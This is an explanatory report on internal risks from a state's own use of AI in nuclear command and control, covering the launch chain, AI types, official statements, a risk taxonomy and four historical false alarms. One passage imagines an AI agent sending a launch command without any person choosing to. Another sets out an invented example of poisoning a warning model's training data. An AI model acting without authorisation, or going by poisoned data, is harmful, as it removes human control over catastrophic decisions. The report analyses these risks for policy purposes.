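# Risks from a State's Own Use of AI in Nuclear Command and Control

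## How is a nuclear launch decided, and where does AI enter?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, procedures, sensors, computers and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to its forces. Nuclear deterrence depends on NC3 because weapons can't deter an attack if a leader can't reliably order their use. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s, when the United States built its first air-defence networks against Soviet bombers. The US military now plans to use artificial intelligence (AI) in more of NC3.

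Much of the worry about that plan is that adversaries might hack, jam or deceive a system. Internal risk, by contrast, is any risk of nuclear use that arises from a state's own systems, people or procedures and needs no hostile act by an adversary. For example, a sensor might register sunlight on high cloud as a missile plume, software might report the false detection with a high confidence score, and a leader with a few minutes to act might believe it. Whether AI makes such a sequence more or less likely depends on where in the launch process it is used and how long people have to check its output.

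The American process is the best example to work through because officials and outside researchers have described it at length. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that nuclear command and control comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems across the armed services. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork that grew program by program over decades. Much of the detail is secret, including the Pentagon's rules for certifying equipment for nuclear use. The order of the steps is therefore better established than any account of the software used in them.

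### From detection to launch

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows the steps to a launch decision through an imagined Russian first strike. The first step is early warning, in which satellites and radars detect an attack before the weapons arrive. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts and California then track the missile in mid-flight.

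The next step is to assess whether the signals mean an attack. The US follows a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles to both indicate an attack before anyone treats it as real. Satellites measure heat and radars measure reflected radio waves, so a glint of sunlight that triggers a false alarm in an infrared detector should not appear on radar.

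The rule adds delay because a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. The rule also requires radars that face the direction the missile comes from. Hays reports that the United States retired its southward-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, and that analysts worry about the gap. The radar half of the check would presumably come later or be weaker for a missile from the south.

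A series of secure conferences follows, connecting the President with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for the nuclear forces. Participants assess the warning data in the early conferences, coordinate the response in a missile attack conference once the signs of a launch become clearer, and oversee the sending of orders in the last. Each conference follows a script so that nobody skips a verification step in the rush.

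The President alone can order nuclear use. A military aide stays nearby with the "football", a briefcase containing war plans and communications equipment. Planners write most of the options in it beforehand. During a crisis, STRATCOM can also prepare tailored options, including limited strikes, in a process called adaptive nuclear planning.

Choosing an option also means choosing when to fire. Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons on sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead has landed. A state can instead wait for the first detonations, or ride out the whole attack and respond afterwards. Hays writes that US plans contain elements of all three and that Washington deliberately keeps its preference ambiguous to discourage a surprise attack. The timing matters a great deal for internal risk because a state that launches on warning must rely on its sensors and the people who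 read them, without the physical proof of an attack that a detonation would provide.

The President authenticates the order by reading codes from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". This step verifies the speaker's identity but does not check whether the attack is real, so an order based on a false alarm would also pass.

The Pentagon's command centre, working with STRATCOM, then turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code, and transmits it along several paths at once, including radio and satellite. Aircraft trailing long wire antennas also send it to submarines using very-low-frequency signals, which penetrate seawater, so the submarines can receive it without surfacing and giving away their position.

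Crews carry out the launch order after checking it against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must act together, and no single person knows enough to complete the procedure. Most US weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that block arming until someone enters the right code. After launch, commanders can recall a bomber, but nobody can disable an intercontinental missile in flight.

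### The minutes available

All of this has to happen while the missile is in flight. Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, depending on the launch point and trajectory. Cortino and Murphy say the first Soviet intercontinental missiles could reach the United States in under 30 minutes. For submarine-launched, regional and hypersonic weapons, Hays says only that the warning time is "minutes". Submarines can fire from close to their targets, which shortens the flight.

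The President gets only part of that time. Detection and assessment take up the first minutes. If the aim is to fire land-based missiles before the incoming warheads reach their silos, enough time must also remain to send the order, for the crews to validate it, and for the missiles to launch. In between, the President has to hear the evidence, ask whether it could be wrong, and decide what to do. The time pressure comes mainly from the vulnerability of silos, command posts and the leader, since missile submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike.

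### Always and never

The whole chain must meet two requirements, which US documents call "always/never". The weapons must always work when the President orders their use, and they must never launch or detonate by accident or without that order. Military writers also call these requirements positive control and negative control.

Either requirement would be easy to meet by itself. A weapon stored in pieces would never go off by mistake, and an unlocked weapon that a hundred people could launch would nearly always be usable. But most measures that serve one requirement weaken the other. Backup command posts let an order get through after Washington is destroyed, but they also add places from which an order can come. For example, if the ground centres fail, a senior officer aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified rules. Locks, sealed codes and two-person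 procedures block a rogue or mistaken launch, but each adds something that can fail, get lost or take too long when the order is genuine. Hays says the designers of the permissive action links meant them to slow the process down, to leave time for a last human check.

Warning systems involve the same conflict between "always" and "never". A false positive is a warning when there is no attack, and a false negative is no warning when there is one. Making a given detector more sensitive reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Requiring two kinds of sensor favors "never", while being ready to launch on warning favors "always". Adding AI might help a valid order get through without helping to stop an invalid one, or the reverse, so a proposal to add it should be assessed on each separately.

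### What "AI" refers to

Officials use the term "AI" for software that works in quite different ways. The oldest kind is fixed-rule automation, in which engineers write the rules in advance and the same input always produces the same output. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that missile early warning relies on software of this kind to identify a launch and its trajectory, which human operators then validate. Cold War early warning radars filtered clutter automatically, and by the 1970s satellites used automated recognition to pick missile plumes out of the infrared background. The rules can be bad, but an engineer can inspect the program to find out why it produced a given output.

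Machine learning software follows patterns it extracts from data rather than rules written by people. Its most powerful form, deep learning, passes data through many layers of simple computing units and has brought large gains in recognising images, speech and electromagnetic signals. Mishra and Reiner add that narrow systems of this type often need retraining when their surroundings change. This is a weakness in a nuclear warning system, because conditions during a real attack would differ from those on any ordinary day.

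Language models are machine-learning systems, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions and draft written analysis. In a command centre, one might summarise intelligence reports or sketch courses of action for a staff officer. A language model does not observe events directly, and it may answer the same question differently each time. According to Mishra and Reiner, nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can see, predict and verify, and few kinds of software fit that preference less well than a language model.

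People do not always use these categories consistently. Mishra and Reiner themselves list expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, as deterministic tools, but then describe them as improving with experience, which a program with fixed rules does not do. A general who tells Congress that his command uses "AI/ML" could mean anything from a maintenance statistic to a chatbot.

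### The American record

Evidence about AI in nuclear command comes from three sources of varying quality. Official statements come from people who know the facts but also have budgets to defend. Contract records show what a government is buying, but seldom where it will be used. Outside analysts infer the rest without access to the systems.

Official language has moved fast. Mishra and Reiner found no direct mention of AI in the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and he spoke of adopting it into the "nuclear systems architecture". His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, went further in March 2026. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes his written testimony: "AI and ML are now integral to USSTRATCOM's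 mission". (ML is machine learning.)

Correll tied that statement to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce, and the function he named was the analysis of large data streams. The statement does not place AI in the warning or launch chain, and STRATCOM has duties beyond nuclear command, including global strike and operations in the electromagnetic spectrum. Salem, in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, reports a similar remark by Correll at STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium. There he listed AI and autonomous systems alongside NC3 as parts of a modernization effort, without saying that they would be built into NC3.

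The contract record is similarly weak evidence of AI's role in a launch decision. Seapower's *GDIT Awarded $1.5 Billion Enterprise IT Modernization Contract* says that the contractor's many tasks include integrating machine learning into the enterprise data of STRATCOM, the nuclear headquarters. However, the contract covers a network that serves all of the command's missions, and the announcement doesn't link the AI to any step of a launch decision.

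Outside analysts disagree about how far states have integrated AI into nuclear command and control. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, call it highly likely that integration of advanced AI is already under way. Part of their case is that OpenAI has arranged for cleared researchers at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories to test its models, and that Anthropic has a classified project with the government to evaluate a Claude model in the nuclear domain. This is weak support, because a laboratory can test what a language model knows about nuclear matters without any warning centre relying on one.

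Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" while the Pentagon concentrates on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They named cyber defence of NC3 as one area where work continues. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

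Still, some plans are specific. At a 2025 symposium, Air Force and Space Force officers described what they want from AI, as reported in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will arrive first in early-warning sensors and decision-support systems. Decision-support systems sort information, make estimates or offer recommendations, but leave the decision to a person. The table matches such claims to the steps of the chain.

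| Step | Use of AI | Status | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Fixed-rule software identifies launches and trajectories | In service | Outside inference (Mishra and Reiner) |
| Detection | Algorithms to tell missiles from clutter | Missile Defense Agency experiments | Official statement, via Hays |
| Assessment | Pathfinder merges data from over 300 military, commercial and government sensors for the North American air defence command | In service | Official statement, via Mishra and Reiner |
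| Conference | Tools that model an adversary's likely reactions | Possible | Outside inference (Hays) |
| Choice of option | Faster reports on the state of US forces, faster drafting of options | Wanted | Official statement, via TWZ |
| Choice of option | Continuous updating of target lists | Expected | Outside inference (Saltini and colleagues) |
| Authentication | Detection of anomalies in codes and messages | Possible | Outside inference (Hays) |
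| Transmission | Choice of the fastest and safest path for an order | Wanted | Official statement, via TWZ |
| Transmission | New communications satellites with room for AI later | On order | Contract record, via Hays |
| Execution | Prediction of equipment failures | Wanted | Official statement, via TWZ |

Of the changes Cotton wants, faster planning of options would alter the chain most. In a November 2024 talk, he imagined a President asking how to carry out some course of action, and said he would rather promise an answer in "a couple of minutes" than in "a couple of hours". He was not describing a surprise attack, and he insisted that AI must never make the decision, but faster planning would also affect how a President could respond to a surprise missile attack. If tailored planning takes hours, only the pre-written options are ready in time. If it takes minutes, advisers could give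 the President a newly drafted strike plan while the missiles are still in the air, with hardly any time for people to examine how the software arrived at it.

Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command made the routing proposal. He argued that with signals going in a hundred directions, some of them compromised, a human operator could not work out the safest path for an order, so AI would have to. In the same session he argued that because software is only as good as its data, a human should stay "in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves. Both remarks are sensible, but they leave open how an operator could check the AI's choice of path if, as Neuman says, operators cannot work out the safest one themselves.

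AI can also enter the nuclear command chain without anyone deciding to put it there. Most NC3 systems serve conventional missions too, so a tool that the Pentagon buys for ordinary warfare may end up shaping what nuclear commanders see. Hays points to the Pentagon's program for connecting sensors and weapons across all the services, whose automated threat detection is meant for conventional operations but is directly relevant to strategic ones. He also describes the new constellations of cheaper warning satellites. The older infrared satellites went through formal nuclear certification, and an alert from them might by itself be enough to wake the President. It is unclear how much weight a warning officer should give to data from the new, uncertified satellites, or to an AI system that combines data from both. The "back seat" that Scharre and Depp describe reflects the Pentagon's priorities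 and offers limited protection against AI entering the chain this way.

### Other nuclear-armed states

Kimball assembles official statements about human control from Russia, China, Britain and France. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. China joined the United States in November 2024 in affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a comparable commitment in a 2022 paper at the United Nations. These statements are very weak evidence about AI deployment, because they concern who decides, and a government could honour them fully whether it used AI throughout its warning system or not at all.

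Outsiders can add mostly structural details. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's system as large, old and built around a single decision-maker, much like the American one. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for automating part of a retaliatory order, but Perimeter dates from the Cold War and is not evidence of modern machine learning. China's system is simpler, and Saltini and colleagues argue that it can adopt new technology quickly because it has no Cold War hardware to refit. That inference draws on a 2019 survey and does not show that China has installed anything. Hays notes that each British Prime Minister writes letters on paper telling submarine captains what to do if all communication is lost.

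In India and Pakistan, collective bodies under the prime minister make nuclear decisions, and both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centre. Saltini and colleagues report concern that this creates single points of failure. The two neighbours would have minutes of warning at best, so fast software might appeal to both governments. This is a guess about motive, and no contract or official statement about equipment supports it.

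None of this shows that these six states are keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, because the public record would look the same if they had classified systems.

### What advocates expect to gain

The first argument for using AI is that there is more data than people have time to review. Cotton complained that terabytes of it would otherwise "hit the floor." Software that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data could show analysts the relevant parts sooner, and Hays reports work on using such software to distinguish real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight. The Federation of American Scientists adds that better detection could strengthen deterrence if governments manage the risks well.

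Better maintenance is the least contested benefit. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the same 2025 symposium that AI could use trends in historical data to predict where equipment will need attention, reducing unexpected interruptions. This would help directly with "always" in a network with parts that date from the Cold War. Hays puts such uses in his lowest category of risk, since a wrong forecast about an antenna leads only to a repair visit.

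AI could also be used in cyber defence. Hays describes a Pentagon research effort on software agents that find and repair intrusions faster than people can. If these agents work, they would help meet both requirements, because an intruder might block a genuine order or send a false one.

The largest claim is that AI could give the leader more time. Hays argues that clearer warning data would allow longer conferences among more decision-makers. This is plausible. If software settles in one minute what now takes four, it frees three minutes, but the President gets them only if procedures reserve them for deliberation. Commanders could as easily use them to launch sooner. Hays himself ranks resilience above speed, since a faster process can move ahead before other sensors corroborate the first alarm. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*,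 Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, warns that AI spread across the whole enterprise may create "false confidence" in the information that leaders see. A President who trusts that information completely would have little reason to use the extra minutes to question it.

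## Which risks come from a state's own systems rather than from an adversary?

A risk is internal if the failure would still be possible without any hostile act by the adversary. Under this test, the adversary still owns missiles and holds exercises and test launches that a warning officer could misread, but it does not attack the state, interfere with its systems, or search for its nuclear forces.

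The table applies the question to failures that often come up in writing about AI and nuclear weapons. The examples are invented.

| Failure | Example | Possible with no hostile act? |
|---|---|---|
| Software error | A fault in tracking code reports a launch that never happened | Yes |
| Misread data | A warning algorithm classifies a satellite launch as a missile attack | Yes |
| Over-trusted advice | Staff pass on a machine's recommendation without checking it | Yes |
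| Misconfiguration | A technician leaves a live system in test mode | Yes |
| Unauthorised action | An officer with access gets around the locks | Yes |
| Jamming | A rival drowns a radio or radar signal in noise | No |
| Spoofing | A rival feeds false signals to a sensor | No |
| Cyberattack | Intruders disable a communications link | No |
| Tracking of submarines | A rival's AI locates missile submarines at sea | No |
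| Data poisoning | A rival tampers with the data used to train a model | No, but it exploits a weakness that the owner installed |
| Rival's reaction | A rival who fears the owner's AI prepares to launch sooner | Yes, but the mistaken launch would be the rival's |
| Strike on a shared command system | A conventional attack destroys a satellite that also serves nuclear forces | No, but the owner chose to share the satellite |
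| Fault in a shared command system | A bad update to a conventional network corrupts a nuclear display | Yes |

Shanahan's Arms Control Association article describes how a minor error in one model could spread through connected systems and have large consequences. Saltini (2025) points out in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that operators who trust a machine too much or too little can also skew a decision, even when the AI has worked properly.

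The risk of misread data is harder to attribute to a state's own systems alone. *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (Arms Control Association, 2024), by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, describes a hypothetical case in which engineers train an early-warning algorithm on thousands of simulated surprise attacks because there are no real ones to use. The algorithm might learn patterns that exist only in the simulations, a fault called overfitting, and then classify a conventional strike as the start of a nuclear attack. This case isn't purely internal, because an adversary has launched the conventional strike. But the state trained the algorithm badly, and the same algorithm could presumably misread a peaceful rocket launch too.

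*Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan, 2019), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, uses the category of unauthorised action for both rogue officials and terrorists with a stolen or home-made bomb. Only the risk from rogue officials comes from a state's own systems.

Other classifications serve other purposes. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) divides the subject into nuclear command and control, the nuclear balance, and conventional systems that use AI. This helps show where AI is used, but it puts coding mistakes and cyberattacks in the same category, command and control. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 experts and concentrates on what adversaries might do with new technology, such as using commercial data to harass or deceive the people who look after nuclear weapons. Most of these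 risks would fail the test because they depend on an adversary, but the paper also mentions invented outputs and the loss of human skills through overuse of AI, which can both occur without one.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the finished model gives wrong outputs. For example, an intruder might plant several thousand doctored radar tracks in an archive, each showing a certain missile labeled "aircraft". Engineers then train warning software on the archive. The software passes its trials because the trial data came from the same archive, but a year later it fails to flag that missile.

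This failure requires an intruder, so the risk is external. But the intruder could succeed only because the owner relied on a model that learns from data, trained it on tracks that nobody had traced to their source, and tested it on more of the same. Those choices would leave the system just as exposed to a contractor who mislabelled the archive by mistake. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that corrupted training data can lead to dangerous decisions because opaque systems make the corruption hard to see, and that a deliberate cyber operation is one way the data can be corrupted.

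The owner can therefore reduce its exposure without knowing whether anyone plans to attack. Threatening retaliation is a weaker remedy, since the victim may never discover the tampering or who did it. Klare and Liang add that the attacker may be too confident that the poisoning worked and so take risks in a crisis.

### The rival's reaction

A state can also endanger itself by frightening a rival. Suppose country A develops AI that combines drone, satellite and radar data well enough to find country B's mobile missile launchers, which B has been counting on to survive a first strike. B could build more launchers, hide them better, or plan to launch on warning. If B plans to launch on warning, a false alarm in its warning system could lead it to destroy A's cities.

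The false alarm would arise within B, but A's tracking system would have given B a reason to act on false alarms. The system is thus an external threat to B, but A's own choice. It may not have to exist to cause harm, since Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising.

There is good evidence that planners worry about this. Su and colleagues cite Tsinghua University researchers who wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared technology for homing in on mobile launchers. They also cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, which argued for putting missiles on road vehicles because AI and better sensors might expose US submarines. The Jamestown Foundation describes a continuing debate among Chinese experts about the threat AI-enabled conventional weapons pose to China's nuclear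 forces.

There is much less evidence that AI has changed any state's launch posture. The US government has claimed that China may be moving towards launch on warning, citing its new missile silos among other things. Su and colleagues say that AI has not yet been directly associated with the early-warning work that such a posture requires. A change in posture could also encourage the use of AI. The Jamestown Foundation argues that China's progress towards launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process warning data, which would add a risk from China's own systems.

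### Entanglement

Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces. The Carnegie Endowment applies the term to missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, to nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or support, and to non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems. Shared command systems matter most for AI. According to Klare and Liang, a primary line of effort in Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's program for connecting sensors and weapons across the services, is to integrate it with NC3 "where appropriate."

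A state might mistake a conventional strike for preparation for a nuclear one. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) argues that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten satellites and other distant equipment that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy might destroy an early-warning satellite because it was helping to defend against conventional missiles. The owner, now partly blind, might conclude that the enemy was preparing a nuclear first strike. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". The risk is external because it requires an attack, but the owner chose to give one satellite both jobs.

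Military staff would normally check a list of conventional targets for anything that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. Klare and Liang warn that AI planning software with bad code or incomplete data might give too little weight to a target's nuclear role, which could lead to an unintended strike on a nuclear command site. The defect would be in the attacker's own system, though it would matter only because the attacker was fighting a war.

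The other danger is that a fault in a conventional system spreads to a nuclear one. Kimball says that misconfigured software meant mainly for conventional operations could cause accidental nuclear use. A fault could also do harm without reaching a weapon. For example, if engineers changed how a conventional network labels exercise data, and nobody updated a nuclear warning display that uses the same feed, the display would show an exercise as a real attack. This would not require an adversary, and it could not happen if the two systems were separate. How likely it is depends on which systems the Pentagon has connected, and the public record doesn't show which ones it has.

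### Four ways to use a nuclear weapon by mistake

Writers use "accidental" and "inadvertent" differently. Wan counts nuclear use prompted by a false alarm as accidental. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) calls it inadvertent and keeps "accidental" for failures of the safeguards on the weapons. Separating four cases is clearer.

In accidental use, a weapon launches or explodes without anyone deciding that it should. A maintenance program might send a valid command to a missile's launch equipment during what was supposed to be a test. If an AI agent sent such a command on its own, that would also be accidental use, since no person made the choice. In unauthorised use, a person without the authority to use a weapon chooses to do so, such as an officer who obtains the codes and fires.

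Use through false belief happens when a leader with full authority orders what he thinks is retaliation, but there has been no attack. Barrett and colleagues list some things people have mistaken for signs of an attack, including weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and training tapes loaded at the wrong time.

Inadvertent escalation happens when actions make a conflict more severe without being meant to. Acton gives an example in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If American forces destroyed DF-26s that they believed were conventional, and some were nuclear, they would have unintentionally destroyed part of China's nuclear arsenal. The mistake in this example is about what the target is, and it happens during a war that has already begun.

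Locks, codes and two-person procedures block accidents and rogue officers, but they don't stop a President who has been misled. This matters for AI because nearly all the uses officials describe involve information and planning, which affect what leaders believe. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to give launch decisions to a machine, and that the realistic dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and shorter decision times. If so, AI will probably raise the risk of false beliefs and inadvertent escalation more than the risk of accidental launch.

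### Why the distinction matters

A state can reduce the risks from its own systems without other states' consent. Klare and Liang, for instance, want the United States to replace its ageing NC3 equipment with systems that do the same jobs under the same layers of human oversight, and to leave out extra software functions. Congress and the Pentagon could do that without a treaty, and it would make American systems safer whether or not Russia or China did the same.

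Deterrence does not reduce internal risks, such as the failure of a computer chip, because it works by persuading an adversary that the harm from retaliation would outweigh the gains from an attack. Some ways of strengthening deterrence, such as keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes, increase internal risks.

A state may be able to reduce one risk on its own, but doing so might increase others. Barrett and colleagues found that the United States and Russia could reduce the risk of war by false alarm if they lowered their alert levels part of the time. They also called for studying the effect on other risks, including deliberate war, before recommending this. A separate question is whether a state benefits from such restraint when its rival does not follow.

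### Does the distinction survive a crisis?

Wan cautions that his categories are not "hard and fast", because the conditions of a crisis can contribute to an accident. One could use the same point to object to the whole test. A leader who would dismiss a false alarm in calm times may believe it when the rival is moving its forces, and any resulting launch would have causes on both sides.

In one version of Barrett and colleagues' model, which they call "Safe Calm", leaders would essentially never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis. If leaders behave this way, a rival's hostile conduct may well contribute to every mistaken launch, and a strict reader of the test would have to call all of them external.

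The test should apply to the failure, but that reading applies it to the war. A chip can fail in a crisis or outside one. In the model, the yearly rate of mistaken launches from ordinary false alarms in a crisis is roughly the product of three factors: the share of time spent in crisis, the number of serious false alarms per year of crisis, and the chance that leaders act on such an alarm. A state that halves its serious false alarms halves this rate, however common crises are. The objection does show that nobody can split the total into internal and external shares, because the factors multiply.

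The factors also affect one another more than the model allows. Barrett and colleagues treat the likelihood of a crisis as independent, though they acknowledge that states' own decisions can influence it. A state that raises its alert level after a false alarm might alarm its rival and help create the crisis. They also assume that both countries would wait for satellites and radars to agree when tensions are low, but would consider launching on a warning from only one type of sensor in a crisis. Actual practice is secret. If the assumption is right, the rival's behaviour creates the pressure, but the state itself sets the rule that allows a launch on weaker evidence and can change it.

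Su and colleagues report that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and that one strike targeted an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear, though he had some reason to dramatise. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) cites the episode as an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure by autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting plans. That goes further than Su and colleagues, who describe the target as an air base and place the AI in the missile.

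Pakistan could not have ruled out an Indian strike by changing its own systems, but it does control how its officers identify a missile and whether anyone may order a nuclear launch on half a minute of evidence. Su and colleagues think the episode gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI to respond faster. If that AI mistook a conventional missile for a nuclear one, the error would come from Pakistan's own system, even though India had launched the missile.

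A state's own faults are hardest to distinguish from enemy action inside the warning centre. When a satellite feed stops during a crisis, the officer on duty may have no way to tell a broken component from enemy jamming, and the two call for very different responses. Engineers can help only beforehand, by providing a second source of warning that does not depend on the same parts.

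## Can AI make early warning safer, or does it add new false alarms?

Early-warning systems have produced false alarms for almost as long as they have existed. In 1960 a US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a missile warning, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents. Operators soon recognised the warning as false. Four later false alarms were more serious, and anyone who argues that AI would make early warning safer has to show that it would have handled alarms like those better.

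The four false alarms had different causes. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors detected no missiles, and the errors arose in the computers and communications equipment that handled warning data. In 1983 a satellite registered sunlight as missiles. In 1995 Russian radars correctly detected a rocket, but it was carrying scientific instruments.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. The screens matched only because the same NORAD computers fed them all, but Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the match made the attack look like more than a local glitch.

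NORAD launched ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post took off without the President. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and told him that 250 missiles were on their way, then raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone President Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems had reported no launches. Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, tells this story in his memoirs, but the numbers are uncertain. A National Security Archive headline gives 1,400 missiles and puts the alarm at eight minutes, while the Union of Concerned Scientists says it ended after six, when satellite data failed to confirm an attack.

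According to the National Security Archive, the NORAD false alarm happened when software for testing its new computers somehow fed a simulated attack into the live display. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that months of testing had not reproduced the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

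The next alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, traced the fault to an integrated circuit in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

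SAC's bomber crews started their engines, but within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and one set of radars also sent their data to the command posts directly, bypassing NORAD, and those feeds showed no launches. The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the attacks shown differed from post to post. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error came back, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

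The 1983 alarm came from the sensor. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow, where his job was to validate satellite warnings. The system reported one American launch, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the probable cause. The satellite's designers had it view the Montana missile fields at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite lined up, and clouds above most of the absorbing air probably reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor.

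Petrov took no action because he thought nobody would start a war with just five missiles. Russia Matters reports that Soviet ground radars also showed no sign of an attack, and that Petrov described his decision as partly an educated guess. He guessed correctly, but both reasons were weaker than they sound. The satellites were meant to give perhaps 30 minutes of warning and the radars at most 15, so the radars would have detected nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Judging the alarm by the number of missiles would have failed in 1979, when false data showed the massive attack that Petrov had learned to expect. It would also have missed a real attack if the United States had started a war with a small strike.

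The fourth alarm came after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when an American and Norwegian team launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Its altitude and range resembled those of a Trident II, a US submarine-launched missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Norwegian foreign ministry had announced the launch a month earlier, but the news never reached the Russian warning crew. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, according to the Nuclear Museum. The alarm ended when the military identified the rocket as harmless.

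People still disagree about how dangerous this was. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but reports that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* says that Russia has never officially disclosed the details, so it's hard to know what the people around Yeltsin believed while the rocket was in the air.

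Nobody has published exact timings for most of these alarms. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* covers four such incidents and estimates that each lasted less than ten minutes. It says that in three of them, officers decided not to respond when satellites showed no sign of an attack. The fourth is presumably the 1983 incident, in which the satellites themselves gave the false warning.

### Are such accidents normal?

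The Russian military said that its system had worked exactly as it should in the 1995 episode. Hart and Goldwater said much the same about 1980. In their view, the electronics produced false information, but people evaluated it correctly and the United States was never close to nuclear war. GAO, Congress's audit office, however, testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions."

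Two theories about hazardous technology underlie this disagreement. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled if one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. High-reliability theorists disagreed. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that an organisation can run dangerous technology with very few serious failures if its leaders put safety first, duplicate the important checks, train people constantly and learn from small mistakes.

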